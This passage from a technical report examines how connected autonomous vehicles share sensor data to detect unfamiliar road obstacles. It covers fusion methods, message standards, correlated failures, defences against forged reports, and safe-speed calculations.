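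The merging step can also lose evidence of an object. Many systems weight each car's features by its detector's confidence, and Yang and colleagues describe two resulting errors. When several cars each have only a few lidar points on an object, their detectors all have low confidence, and the system can discard evidence that would have been convincing when combined. A confident false alarm from one car can also outweigh everything the others send.

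Yang and colleagues instead weight the features by the density of each car's lidar points. Their network estimates an uncertainty U between 0 and 1 for every cell, with high values where points are sparse. For two cars, the weight of the first is roughly

(1 − U₁) / ((1 − U₁) + (1 − U₂)).

If the lead car has an uncertainty of 0.2 at the sofa and the follower has 0.9, their weights are 0.8/0.9 and 0.1/0.9, or 89 and 11 per cent. The nearer car gets more weight even if its detector has little confidence. But lidar density measures how thoroughly a car has scanned a place, not whether its network has interpreted the scan correctly. If the lead car's network has encoded the sofa as background, that mistake gets 89 per cent of the weight. Yang and colleagues treat densely scanned background as reliable evidence that no object is present, which is reasonable for familiar objects but risky for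 unfamiliar ones.

### Sharing object lists

In late fusion, each car detects objects itself and sends a list of them. If each entry takes 50 bytes, sending 20 objects ten times a second uses 80 kilobits per second, less than 1% of a 10-megabit-per-second channel.

This design is most likely to miss the sofa, because the other cars learn about it only if the sender's detector has drawn a box around it. The design also discards weak evidence. Suppose three cars start from even odds, each calculates a 70 per cent chance that the sofa's patch of road is occupied, and each reports only objects above 90 per cent. None of them would report the sofa. If their measurements were independent, pooling them would give a combined probability of 93 per cent, as with three independent reflections in an occupancy grid.

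If a car detects an unknown object, such as a sofa, the message format determines how much the other cars learn. ETSI's *Collective Perception Service* (2023), the European specification for these messages, requires a position for every object but makes class and size optional, so a car can report something it can't classify. ETSI also defines a class for objects that fit none of the named types. According to the message definitions for the robot software ROS, a sender can choose values such as "unknown" or "single object" within that class. SAE J3224, the American standard for sensor-sharing messages, also allows an unknown type.

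Labelling the sofa "other" can even lead to more frequent updates. Under ETSI's standard rules, a sender should report all pedestrians, animals and "other" objects again once any of them has gone unreported for half the maximum interval between messages. It has to report a stationary vehicle again only after the full interval. If that interval is one second, the other cars get an update on the sofa about every half-second when it is labelled "other", and about once a second when it is mislabelled "parked car".

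Before that, the sofa has to pass a quality threshold. The sender rates how long it has tracked the object, how confident its detector has been and how consistently it has detected the object, each from 0 to 15, then takes a weighted average and rounds it down. The age rating rises by one every tenth of a second. With equal weights, a car that the sender has tracked for two seconds, with 95 per cent confidence and no gaps, gets ratings of 15, 14 and 15 and an overall score of 14. A sofa that it found 0.3 seconds ago, with 30 per cent confidence and detections in 60 per cent of frames, gets 3, 4 and 9 and scores 5. If the threshold is above 5, the sender doesn't report the sofa just when a warning would be most useful. ETSI also lets senders use their own selection rules, so an operator could exempt unidentified objects in a traffic lane from the threshold.

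If a car leaves an object out of its message, the other cars lose a warning and can also wrongly infer that the road there is empty. An earlier ETSI report included a separate part of the message for free space, but the 2023 specification leaves the receiver to work it out. The sender describes the area its sensors cover and how confident it is of correctly detecting objects and empty areas there. The receiver draws lines from the sensor past the edges of each reported object, treats the area behind the object as hidden, and treats the rest of the covered area as unoccupied. If the sender missed or withheld the sofa, the receiver may calculate that the sofa's patch of road is empty. That patch then looks like free space that a sensor has observed, although the calculation partly depends on the absence of a report.

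A sender can report lower confidence for part of its coverage, but only if something indicates a problem there. ETSI warns that senders don't include every known object in every message, so receivers have to keep track of earlier reports, though this can't help with an object that no sender has reported.

### What the cooperative datasets label

Most published improvements in cooperative perception concern familiar objects. All 232,913 labelled boxes in OPV2V, a widely used dataset from a driving simulator, surround vehicles. DAIR-V2X and V2X-Real, recorded on real roads, also label pedestrians but still use fixed lists of classes. A system that correctly drew a box around an unlabelled sofa would get no credit in a standard test on any of the three datasets, and the box would normally count as a false alarm.

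On OPV2V, Guo and colleagues found that cars sharing lidar data detected vehicles more accurately than a car working alone. Early fusion and late fusion both had an average precision of 96 per cent. This is good evidence that pooling helps with distant and hidden vehicles, at least in simulation. It is little evidence about unexpected objects such as a sofa, because every detector had been trained on vehicles, the class being tested. Late fusion can match early fusion when the senders' detectors work well, but not for an object that none of them draws a box around.

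A fairer test would leave one type of object out of training. For example, researchers could train a cooperative system on data without buses, then count how many buses it detects with and without other cars' data. They could also record how many of those buses were in each car's view, to separate the value of an extra viewpoint from any improvement in recognition.

### Driving with late or misplaced data

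Qiu and colleagues tested AutoCast in the CARLA driving simulator, in scenes where a blocked view made a car acting alone crash or get stuck. They report that AutoCast prevented all of these failures. It worked with up to 40 vehicles in radio range and kept safety-critical objects in view for two to four times as long as existing schemes did. In a trial with real radios, the link appeared able to carry the planned transmissions on time.

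AutoCast assumes that each vehicle knows its own position precisely at all times. Guo and colleagues also used CARLA to test what happens when that assumption fails. Their car cooperated with roadside units, and the simulator placed a new unit 12 metres ahead of the car every five seconds, so the car had roadside support much more often than it would on most real roads. They kept only routes that the car completed without a violation when it had perfect information, so that they could attribute any crash to perception.

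They then delayed the shared data by half a second to a second. In separate runs, they shifted the partner's reported position by up to 0.6 metres along each axis and rotated it by up to 0.6 degrees. F-Cooper and V2X-ViT in the table are both intermediate-fusion systems.

| System | Routes with a collision, normal conditions | With delay | With position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 36.8% | – | – |
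| Early fusion | 26.3% | 31.6% | 42.1% |
| Late fusion | 26.3% | 36.8% | 31.6% |
| F-Cooper | 31.6% | 31.6% | 42.1% |
| V2X-ViT | 26.3% | 42.1% | 26.3% |

All four cooperative systems did better than the single vehicle under normal conditions, but three did worse than the single vehicle under one kind of interference. Every figure in the table is a multiple of one nineteenth, which suggests that only 19 routes remained after the selection. If so, the single vehicle crashed on seven routes and most of the cooperative systems on five. A difference of two routes could easily be luck, so the table is better evidence that interference can cancel the benefit than for any ranking of the systems.

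The size of the position errors makes the result plausible. At 50 metres, a rotation of 0.6 degrees moves an object about half a metre sideways. A further shift of 0.6 metres brings the total to 1.1 metres, roughly a third of a lane. In early fusion, the follower's software might then receive two blurred, partial outlines of a sofa instead of one dense outline. In late fusion, it might receive a report that wrongly places the sofa on the hard shoulder.

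Delay affects moving and stationary objects differently. In the half-second to a second that Guo and colleagues tested, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers 7 to 14 metres, so a delayed report places it that far behind its true position. The sofa's reported position remains correct because the sofa doesn't move, and the delay only reduces the follower's warning time.

Guo and colleagues also counted errors during the last ten seconds of each route. They separated misses that cooperation caused, of objects the car would have detected alone, from misses that cooperation failed to correct. On routes that ended in a violation, early fusion caused an average of 2.8 misses and failed to correct 78.6. Some of the uncorrected objects may have been out of range of every sensor, but the roadside unit evidently didn't help detect most of the objects the car missed, even familiar ones.

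With delayed data, the misses caused by early fusion rose from 2.8 to 21.7. Late fusion caused only 0.3 normally and 0.1 with delay. A likely reason is that a late-fusion car completes its own list of objects before merging anyone else's, so bad outside data are less likely to erase what it has already found. An operator who cares about unknown objects should want the same protection in the other designs, so that a partner's data cannot erase a solid block that the car's own lidar has registered in its lane.

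### When every car makes the same mistake

Pooling helps largely because one car may detect an object that another has missed. This happens less often when the cars tend to miss the same objects.

Suppose each of three cars misses 10 per cent of the unfamiliar objects that all of them have in view. If the misses are independent, all three cars miss 0.1³, or 0.1 per cent, of the objects. Suppose instead that a fifth of each car's misses have a common cause, such as a gap in the training data, that affects all three cars. These shared misses cover 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 per cent, of the objects. Each car also misses another 8 per cent independently, and those misses coincide for 0.08³, or about 0.05 per cent, of the objects. In total, all three cars miss about 2.05 per cent of the objects, roughly 20 times the rate if all misses were independent.

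For n cars that each miss a share m of the objects, with a share β of those misses common to all, the chance that every car misses an object is approximately

βm + ((1 − β)m)^n.

Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model. Adding cars makes the second term shrink quickly, but it has no effect on βm.

| Cars | Independent misses | 5% common | 20% common | 50% common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
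| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.4% | 2.6% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.59% | 2.05% | 5.01% |
| 10 | almost 0% | 0.50% | 2.00% | 5.00% |

When the cars share 20 per cent of their misses, going from three cars to ten barely improves detection. Reducing that share to 5 per cent lets two cars do better than ten did at 20 per cent.

The figure of 20 per cent is only an illustration, and the share could be much higher for a fleet with identical software. If the software always misses one kind of object in ten and always detects the other nine, every miss is common to all the cars, and a thousand cars together miss the same 10 per cent of objects as one car.

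Two Waymo cars made the same mistake in Phoenix on 11 December 2023, when they hit the same pickup a few minutes apart. According to Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), a tow truck was pulling the pickup, which faced backwards and sat at an angle across a centre turn lane and a traffic lane. The tow truck kept going after the first collision. Neither Waymo car had a passenger, nobody was hurt, and the damage was minor.

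Waymo attributed the collisions to its software incorrectly predicting how the pickup would move. The pickup and the tow truck had persistently pointed in different directions. Waymo does not mention a failure to detect the truck or say whether the first car warned the second.

As with the patrol cars in San Francisco, an object list might not have helped, because the second car's software could have made the same wrong prediction from it. The truck's reported position would also soon have been out of date, since a tow truck at 50 km/h travels 2.5 kilometres in three minutes. A more useful report would have described the collision and the truck, so that another car could recognise the truck and keep its distance even if it couldn't predict the truck's path correctly. Waymo began installing a fix nine days later and finished on 12 January 2024.

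### Making failures less alike

A car can find more unfamiliar objects by pooling observations with a less accurate car that uses a different detector than with one that uses the same detector. Suppose a car misses 10 per cent of unfamiliar objects, and a second car with the same detector also misses 10 per cent. If a fifth of each car's misses have a shared cause and the rest are independent, together they miss 0.02 + 0.08 × 0.08, or about 2.6 per cent. If the second car instead has a different detector and misses 20 per cent, independently of the first, together they miss 0.1 × 0.2, or 2 per cent.

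Cars that pool observations are never fully independent, even when they come from different manufacturers. Two companies may train on similar images, use similar class lists and buy the same lidar. Their cars also face the same physical conditions. Lidars from five makers may all miss a very dark sofa that one ordinary camera records clearly. At night, the camera may fail instead. Cars with a mixture of sensors should have fewer misses in common, especially if their developers also trained them on different data.

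Even identical cars can be less likely to miss the same object when they see it from different positions. A polished surface may reflect a pulse away from the lead car's lidar and back towards that of a car in the next lane. A pile of cushions that looks like road from the front may look like an object from the side. The calculation with a fixed ceiling of 20 per cent is therefore too pessimistic when recognition depends on angle or distance, but it is more accurate when the object is of a type the software never learned.

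Guo and colleagues found that groups of cars that mixed lidar and cameras detected familiar objects, in this case ordinary vehicles, less accurately than groups in which every car used lidar. With late fusion, average precision fell from 96 per cent for lidar alone to 87 per cent for the mixture. With AttFusion, an intermediate fusion method, it fell from 93 to 71 per cent. A developer who tested only on vehicles would conclude that every car should use the same lidar, but that choice might increase the number of unfamiliar objects that all the cars miss.

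Intermediate fusion has a further drawback here, because the receiver has to use features that another car's network produced. The simplest solution is to give every car the same network, but then every car has the same gaps in what it can detect. Yang and colleagues mention several projects that try to make different networks' features compatible. With raw data or object lists, each car can keep its own detector. Qiu and colleagues chose raw points partly because the receiver can then run its own detector on them, whereas a list of boxes would limit it to what the sender's detector could find.

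### Disagreement as a warning

If two cars can see the same patch of road, and one reports a solid object while the other reports empty road, at least one of them is wrong. The conflict shows that something needs attention, even if neither car recognises the object.

*Multiagent Sensor Fusion for Connected & Autonomous Vehicles to Enhance Navigation Safety*, by Saxena, Isukapati and colleagues, presents a method based on such conflicts. Once a second, each car sends the others a low-resolution map of the distances to the obstacles it has found, with a measure of uncertainty for each. The receiving car converts these maps to its own point of view and merges them without including its own data. It then compares the merged estimate with its own where the two overlap.

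The software compares the two estimates of each distance at every percentile of their probability distributions, checking whether they differ by more than a set tolerance, such as 5 per cent of the car's own figure. If fewer than 95 percentiles agree, it concludes that the car has probably missed something. Suppose a car has missed the sofa and measures the distance to a barrier 80 metres away, while the other cars' data put an obstacle 40 metres away in the same direction. The estimates differ by about half the car's own figure at every percentile, so almost no percentiles agree and the software flags a miss.

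The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University, simulated lane changes on a two-mile stretch of three-lane highway with 50, 100 or 200 vehicles. Half the vehicles were autonomous, and between 5 and 20 per cent of those had faulty sensors. They ran each combination 50 times with different traffic. The method corrected about 70 to 82 per cent of misses when the comparison involved two cars, 82 to 92 per cent with three, and 95 to 99 per cent with five or more. It did slightly worse as the share of faulty cars rose.

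These results are encouraging for a car with a bad sensor among cars with good ones. They don't extend to an object that every car misses, because the simulation counted only other vehicles and the road's geometry as obstacles, and the researchers assumed that only a minority of cars had very noisy data. If every car's software removes the sofa from its map, the maps all match and the test detects no error. The simulation also had no false alarms, so the results don't show how often the method would report a miss on an empty road.

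The same reasoning applies to disagreements over labels. Suppose 1 per cent of the objects that two cars compare are unfamiliar, and the cars disagree about 40 per cent of those but only 2 per cent of the familiar ones. In 10,000 comparisons, the 100 unfamiliar objects produce 40 disagreements and the 9,900 familiar ones produce 198. A disagreement therefore raises the chance that an object is unfamiliar from 1 per cent to 40/238, or about 17 per cent. That is enough to justify a closer look but hardly an emergency stop. The cars agree about the other 60 unfamiliar objects, so agreement between similar cars is weak evidence that their label is correct.

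Cars also disagree for reasons unrelated to unknown objects, including false or forged reports. Within the range that Guo and colleagues tested, the position error at 50 metres can be 1.1 metres, which can make one familiar object look like two conflicting ones. Saxena and colleagues largely avoided this problem by assuming accurate positioning. On a real road, the software would have to allow for the uncertainty in each car's position before concluding from a mismatch that a car had missed an object.

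A car also has to compare observations before it merges them. If three cars' features are averaged with equal weight and only one car has registered the sofa, the sofa's signal drops to a third of its strength, and the detector that works on the merged features may miss it. The signal might have been a false alarm or come from the only car with a clear view, but the averaged features no longer show that the cars disagreed.

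Comparing object lists avoids the averaging, but the receiver needs to know whether the other car could see the place in question. ETSI's description of sensor coverage and hidden areas provides much of this information, but the receiver still can't determine whether the other car detected nothing there or withheld a low-quality detection. To use disagreement as a warning, cars would have to send some of the doubtful detections that a quality threshold is meant to remove, and accept more false alarms.

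## When should a vehicle believe a hazard report from elsewhere?

A car travelling at 90 km/h receives a message that an unidentified object is lying in its lane 200 metres ahead, too far away for its own sensors to check. The message comes from the car that detected the sofa, and no other vehicle has reported anything there. The message could be wrong in at least four ways, each needing a different remedy.

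The lead car may report a hazard in error, for example by classifying steam from a drain as a solid object. A different kind of sensor will often reveal this mistake. The report may also be outdated because the obstacle, such as a sofa, has since been removed, or it may give the wrong position for an obstacle that is still there. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative Safety Intelligence over V2X Networks*, note that satellite positioning can be accurate to centimetres but becomes less reliable in tunnels and among tall buildings, which block or reflect the signals. Antonopoulos, Bolovinou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Line of Sight*, tested the effect of position errors on a simulated roundabout with six connected vehicles, merging the vehicles' observations into a grid. When the vehicles knew their exact positions, about 87 per cent of the cells marked as occupied were actually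 occupied. With typical position errors of 2 metres, the figure fell to 70 per cent.

Finally, somebody who controls the sending car may have deliberately reported a sofa that isn't there. This is harder to detect than a sensor fault because a forger can make the false data look plausible.

### What a digital signature proves

The sender's computer signs a message by using a secret key to calculate a number from the contents. The receiver checks that number with a matching public key. The check fails if the message was altered on the way or the sender has no registered key. This stops outsiders from posing as a vehicle in the network, but it doesn't test whether the contents are true. The lead car's signature would be equally valid whether the car had detected a sofa or a cloud of steam.

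Cryptographic protection does not stop a forger who controls a registered vehicle. *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) explains that the forger can change the data before the software packs them into a protected message. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) calls this an insider attack, since the sender already has valid keys. Some check on the contents is therefore necessary, although the ETSI specification for perception messages makes it optional.

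A signature lets a receiver link several messages to one sender and build up a record of that sender's reliability. But under ETSI's privacy scheme, a vehicle changes its identifier from time to time and then has to report all its detected objects as new. A receiver that had learned to trust the lead car would have to start again after each change.

### One report and two silences

False reports of ordinary vehicles are easier to check than false reports of unknown objects, because every car nearby should be able to detect a vehicle. If one car reports an unknown object, such as a sofa, and two others don't, the report may be false, or it may come from the only car whose software can detect the object. The messages look the same in both cases, and a majority vote would discard the report either way. Antonopoulos and colleagues treat a car whose report conflicts with several others as less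 reliable than one whose report conflicts with a single car's. This is sensible if the cars make independent mistakes, but two cars with the same software may make the same mistake.

Bayes' rule is a better guide because it weighs each observation by how much more likely it is if the sofa exists:

odds after = odds before × P(observation if sofa) / P(observation if no sofa).

Suppose the chance that an object is lying on this stretch of road is 1 in 1,000 before any reports. The lead car reports a real object 50 per cent of the time, and reports one on an empty road 0.1 per cent of the time. It now reports an object, which multiplies the odds by 500, from 1/999 to about 0.5, or a probability of 33 per cent. Two other cars with partial views of the road have reported nothing.

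If neither car could see the sofa's patch of road, they would have reported nothing whether or not the sofa was there, so the probability remains 33 per cent. If both could see it but their detectors have no class for furniture, each might report nothing 90 per cent of the time when a sofa is there and 99 per cent of the time when the road is empty. Each car's lack of a report then multiplies the odds of a sofa being there by only 0.9/0.99, or 0.91.

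Measuring free space gives much stronger evidence. Suppose each car's lidar measured road surface across the whole patch, a result it would produce 10 per cent of the time with a sofa there and 95 per cent of the time without one. Each observation multiplies the odds that a sofa is there by about 0.105.

| What the other two cars did | Chance that the sofa is there |
|---|---|
| Had no view of the patch | 33% |
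| Had a view but detected no object | 29% |
| Observed free space, with fully shared errors | 5% |
| Observed free space, with independent errors | 0.6% |

In the third row, the second car always repeats the first car's mistakes, so its observation adds nothing.

Current methods distinguish only some of these cases. Antonopoulos and colleagues leave a cell's probability unchanged when a vehicle has no view of it. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents SABER, a system for detecting compromised senders. SABER treats a vehicle's silence as evidence against an object only if the vehicle has reported that the location is visible. But a vehicle can report a location as visible while its detector misses a sofa there, and neither method distinguishes that case from one in which the vehicle has measured the space as free.

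The result also depends heavily on the starting probability. Antonopoulos and colleagues start each cell at a 50 per cent chance of being occupied. In this example, that would raise the 33 per cent to 99.8 per cent and the 0.6 per cent to 85 per cent. Even odds are reasonable when nothing is known, but they are far too high for something as rare as a sofa on a motorway.

### More caution, but no permission

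Even a 0.6 per cent chance may be a good reason to slow down. If hitting the sofa is 1,000 times as bad as losing a few seconds, and slowing down would prevent the crash, then slowing down is worthwhile at any probability above 0.1 per cent.

A vehicle may act more cautiously because of a report from elsewhere, but it should not rely on that report alone to enter space that its own sensors have not checked. Suppose a fleet acts on 100,000 outside reports a day and one in 10,000 is wrong. If the ten wrong reports describe hazards that don't exist, ten cars slow down unnecessarily. If they describe occupied lanes as empty, and the cars move into those lanes without checking, there could be ten collisions.

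*Leveraging External Hazard Data to Safeguard Automated Driving System* (Hasan, Shakeri and Westphal) describes a design from the German Aerospace Center that applies the cautious half of this rule. A hazard message can only move the car from its default state to a cautious state, in which it slows down, avoids unnecessary sideways manoeuvres and brakes no harder than is comfortable. The car can make an emergency stop only if its own sensors detect the hazard.

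The car enters the cautious state when the reported distance d_ext meets the condition

d_int < d_ext ≤ d_int + (v² − v_c²)/(2a),

where d_int is the range at which its own sensors can detect the hazard, v is its normal speed, v_c is its cautious speed and a is a gentle braking rate. The last term is the distance it needs to slow down. In the team's simulation, the car slowed from 90 to 60 km/h and could detect the hazard from about 75 metres. At a braking rate of 2 metres per second squared, chosen here for illustration, it needs 87 metres to slow down and so begins about 162 metres before the reported position.

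The table gives average results from ten runs of each version. Time to collision is how long the car would take to hit the hazard if it kept its speed.

| Outside report | Speed at detection | Time to collision | Braking needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5 km/h | 3.10 s | 3.31 m/s² |
| Accurate | 59.6 km/h | 4.50 s | 1.27 m/s² |
| Hazard 50 m nearer than reported | 71.5 km/h | 3.73 s | 1.96 m/s² |

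So a report with a large position error still helped. Hasan and colleagues also argue that outside data never makes the car less safe. If a hazard is imaginary, the car slows briefly. If nobody reports a real one, the car relies on its own sensors as before. If the hazard is nearer than reported, the car has at least begun to slow, and if it is farther away, the car has returned to normal driving before reaching it.

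The simulation had one lane and one stationary hazard, and the team assumed authentic senders and left delayed or lost messages to future work. The rule for leaving the cautious state is also a problem. The car returns to normal driving if its own sensors haven't detected a hazard by the time the reported one should be within range. A car that can't recognise a sofa would therefore slow down for the warning, detect nothing at 75 metres, and speed up again towards the sofa. It would be no worse off than a car that had received no warning, but it would have discarded a correct one. For unknown objects, it would be better for the car to stay cautious until it has positively observed free space at the reported position.

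### Could false hazards stop the traffic?

If cars slow down for unconfirmed reports, somebody could delay traffic along a whole road by forging reports. Graded slowing limits the damage. In the example with gentle braking, a car that slows to 60 km/h, finds the road clear at 75 metres and accelerates at the same gentle rate loses about 1.4 seconds. If a single message could trigger an emergency stop, the same forgery might cause a pile-up.

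Repeated false reports would still be a serious nuisance, since one about every 85 metres could keep traffic at 60 km/h indefinitely. Hasan and colleagues say that comfortable braking creates no risk of a rear-end collision, but their tests didn't include interactions with other traffic. A car doing 60 km/h is somewhat hazardous on a motorway where most people drive at 110 km/h.

Expiry times help with outdated reports as well as forged ones. ETSI limits a message's lifetime in the network to one second, but the receiver still has to decide how long to act on the report. A report of a running deer may be useless after a few seconds, whereas a sofa could stay in the road for an hour. When a report expires, the car should treat it as unknown whether the location is clear, because the obstacle may still be there.

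When a vehicle checks reports with its own sensors, it ends most false alarms within seconds. An operator can also investigate a sender whose reported hazards repeatedly turn out not to exist. A single missing hazard is weak evidence against the sender, because somebody may have cleared it before the vehicle arrived.

The other objection is that some benefits of coordination depend on trusting reports that a space is clear. A car stuck behind a lorry on a two-lane road could overtake sooner if it accepted another vehicle's assurance that the oncoming lane was empty. Under the asymmetric rule, it has to wait until it can check the lane itself. The assurance can still help the car choose when to move over slightly and look, but the car loses some of the time that coordination was meant to save.

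An operator might make an exception for a very reliable source, such as a roadside unit whose sensors positively measure free space, but would need extremely strong evidence of that reliability. If a fleet made 100,000 such manoeuvres a day and could tolerate one false assurance a year, no more than one assurance in 36.5 million could be wrong. Tests with a few hundred scenes are far too small to demonstrate an error rate that low.

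### Comparing maps of free and occupied space

A car can also check whether reports are physically consistent with one another. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues built a system called Collaborative Anomaly Detection (CAD) in which every vehicle shares a map of free, occupied and unknown areas. The software uses lidar to mark anything that stands up from the road, such as a sofa, as occupied without identifying it. In each direction, it marks the road as free up to the first such object, and marks areas that are hidden or more than 50 metres away as unknown.

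The receiving car first looks for places that one map marks as free and another as occupied. It then merges the maps and compares the result with the boxes from its object detector. A box in free space may be a false object, while an occupied area with no box may be an obstacle that the detector missed or that someone has hidden. If two other cars disagree about a place, the merged map marks it as unknown. That is sensible when only one car reports a sofa, provided the planner doesn't treat unknown space as free. If the receiving car's own map disagrees with another car's, the receiving car uses its own.

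Zhang and colleagues report that CAD detected 91.5 per cent of attacks with a false-positive rate below 3 per cent, although in their breakdown of simulated attacks it detected 81 to 84 per cent of those aimed at a particular object. When they also counted ordinary detector errors, CAD found 80 to 85 per cent of false objects in these tests but only 38 to 43 per cent of missing ones, mainly because many of the missing objects were beyond the maps' range. Each map is about 10 kilobytes, and the whole check takes 92 milliseconds, so a car can run it within one lidar cycle. In trials based on recordings from three real cars at a test site, CAD warned at least 1.5 seconds before a collision or hard braking.

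CAD also corrects for outdated data by sending each object's motion along with its position, so the receiver can estimate where the object is now. In a test with half of the lidar frames delayed by a tenth of a second, this correction raised detection of false objects from 35 to 60 per cent, and of missing ones from 15 to 40 per cent.

CAD works only if at least one honest vehicle can see the disputed place, and it can miss small conflicts. Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026) report in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* that CAD ignores areas of disagreement smaller than about 2.7 square metres. A sofa measuring 2 metres by 0.9 metres covers 1.8 square metres, so a disagreement about whether it is there might not trigger an alert. A lower threshold would cover the sofa but would also cause more false alarms from minor map errors.

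The same paper tested small, persistent changes to the reported positions of real vehicles. Existing defences, including CAD, detected fewer than 13 per cent of these changes. A new check that focuses on objects likely to affect the car's path detected 58 to 84 per cent, with a false-positive rate of 5 per cent.

### Choosing which senders to trust

Some defences judge the sender instead of the individual report. *Among Us* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2023) presents ROBOSAC, which compares what a vehicle detects alone with what it detects after adding data from a random group of partners. If the two results differ too much, ROBOSAC tries another group. *CP-uniGuard* (2025) also selects partners by their agreement with the receiving vehicle, without needing an estimate of how many are malicious.

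Overall agreement is a weak test for a single false object. If a partner agrees about 20 vehicles but reports a sofa that isn't there, it is still right about 20 of 21 objects. In Liu and colleagues' tests, ROBOSAC rejected between 2 and 6 per cent of compromised senders, hardly more than the share of honest ones it rejected. For the same reason, the test would also let through a correct report of a sofa from the only car that had detected it.

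Hallyburton and Pajic's system, MATE, continually estimates how far to trust each sender and each reported object. It calculates what each sender should have been able to see, so it doesn't penalise a car for missing something hidden behind a lorry. In simulation, it identified compromised senders with nearly 90 per cent accuracy and reduced the error caused by attacks by 94 per cent.

MATE combines a sender's record across all objects, so many correct reports can outweigh one persistent false one. In a simplified version, trust is the number of correct reports plus one, divided by the total number of reports plus two. Suppose that in each of ten frames, a sender correctly reports 19 vehicles and also reports one sofa that isn't there. It has made 190 correct reports and 10 false ones, so its trust score is 191/202, or 95 per cent. If the software scores the sofa separately, the score for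 the sofa is 1/12, or 8 per cent. SABER first looks for repeated disagreements about one object, then scores each of these disagreements separately and caps the sender's overall trust at the lowest of these scores.

Liu and colleagues compared MATE and SABER on simulated traffic with three to five connected vehicles, using attacks that lasted ten frames. When a sender added one nonexistent vehicle to its object list, MATE flagged 11 per cent of the compromised senders and SABER flagged all of them. SABER also flagged about 6 per cent of the honest senders, compared with 10 per cent for MATE. When the sender hid a real vehicle, MATE flagged 97 per cent of the compromised senders and SABER flagged 90 per cent, but MATE also flagged 15 per cent of the honest senders, compared with about 3 per cent for SABER.

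These results are good for vehicles, but SABER could wrongly penalise the lead car for reporting the sofa. It treats persistent disagreement about a nearby object as suspicious because most honest errors in its test data were brief and most occurred more than 50 metres away. A correct report of a sofa is also persistent and may concern something nearby. If two other cars report that they can see the patch but their software ignores sofas, SABER could treat the sofa as nonexistent and reduce its trust in the only car that was right. Because SABER uses the lowest score, this would also reduce the credibility of the lead car's other reports. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a conflict can remain unresolved when there is only one honest observer, and that false alarms could suppress useful observations.

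An operator can reduce this risk by limiting the effect of a low trust score. A low score could make the receiving car slow down less sharply in response to the lead car's report, but the car would still have to observe free space at the reported position before returning to full speed.

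## How should a vehicle plan around an object it cannot identify?

A vehicle can detect an obstacle and still choose the wrong action. An empty Waymo car that detected floodwater on 20 April 2026 "proceeded at reduced speed", according to Waymo's recall report to NHTSA. The water swept the car into Salado Creek in San Antonio, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). Waymo left the report's cause-of-defect field blank, so it is unclear why the software only slowed the car.

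SFist's *Glitch Allows Waymos to Enter Flooded Roads, Prompting Probe, Voluntary Recall* (2026) guesses that Waymo had over-corrected after its cars stopped in traffic because of small puddles. Its only evidence is a video, but stopping too readily does cause problems. Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that on 18 November, robotaxis that couldn't get through flooded streets in San Francisco caused traffic jams, and Waymo paused its service there.

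Slowing down usually helps because it makes a collision less violent and gives the car time for a better look. It helps much less if the car then drives into deep water, so the car has to remain able to stop at the water's edge until it has judged the depth.

### How fast can a car go and still stop?

Between detecting an object and starting to brake, a car travelling at speed v covers vt metres, where t is the delay. It then slows at a steady rate a, which takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, so it covers another v²/(2a) metres. The stopping distance is therefore

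d = vt + v²/(2a).

At 30 m/s (108 km/h), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², the car needs 15 + 75 = 90 metres to stop. If it can detect a sofa only from 60 metres away, it will hit the sofa at 19 m/s (68 km/h).

Solving the same equation for v gives the highest speed at which the car can stop within a given detection range:

v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at.

For 60 metres, this is √(9 + 720) − 3, or 24 m/s. The table also gives speeds for a slippery road, where the car can brake at only 3 m/s².

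| Detection range | Highest speed, braking at 6 m/s² | Highest speed, braking at 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 46 km/h | 34 km/h |
| 60 m | 86 km/h | 63 km/h |
| 100 m | 114 km/h | 83 km/h |

The car's maximum speed has to be based on the detection range for the hardest-to-detect obstacle that it must not hit. A car that detects lorries at 200 metres but a dark sofa at 60 should use 60 metres. Any extra delay also lowers the maximum speed. If the software waits another 0.2 seconds to confirm a detection, the maximum speed for a 60-metre range falls from 24 to 23 m/s.

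Few human drivers obey this rule on a dark motorway, and a car doing 86 km/h where everyone else does 110 also creates a risk. A developer might reasonably accept a very small chance of hitting a sofa to keep up with traffic. To make that decision, the developer needs to know how often sofas turn up and how far away the car detects them. The alternative is to keep the car off fast roads until its detection range improves.

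### Hidden areas

A bend or a parked lorry can limit the view to well below the sensors' range. If the car can see only 40 metres of road before a bend, the formula gives a maximum speed of 19 m/s (69 km/h), so that the car can stop if something is lying just out of sight. On a single-track road, an oncoming car might need half of that distance to stop, which leaves each car 20 metres and lowers the limit to 46 km/h.

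Objects that come from the side need a different calculation. The planner assumes that somebody is standing just out of sight, for example behind a parked food truck, and could run out at any moment. Let τ be the time this imagined person would take to reach the car's path. When the person appears, the car is safe if it is far enough away to stop. It is also safe if its front will have passed the crossing point within τ seconds. One of the two is always true if the car covers at least its stopping distance in τ seconds:

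vτ ≥ vt + v²/(2a), which simplifies to v ≤ 2a(τ − t).

A child who runs at 3 m/s from a point 3 metres to the side takes one second to reach the car's path. With the same brakes and delay as before, the car's speed limit is 2 × 6 × 0.5 = 6 m/s, or 22 km/h. If the car moves one metre away from the child, τ rises to 1.33 seconds and the limit to 36 km/h. If the child is only 1.5 metres from the path, τ equals the delay, and no speed is safe. The formula covers only the front of the car, so somebody could still run into its side.

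A planner that applied this rule strictly could barely drive down a street lined with parked cars, so developers have to make a milder assumption, such as a walking pace, or accept some risk. The rule also works only if the software distinguishes hidden areas from free space. If it treats every place without a reported object as free, the rule won't make it slow down beside the food truck.

### Reachable sets

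The planner must account for where a detected object might go. Prediction software usually estimates the most likely path, whereas a reachable set contains every place the object could be at a given time, within assumed limits on its motion.

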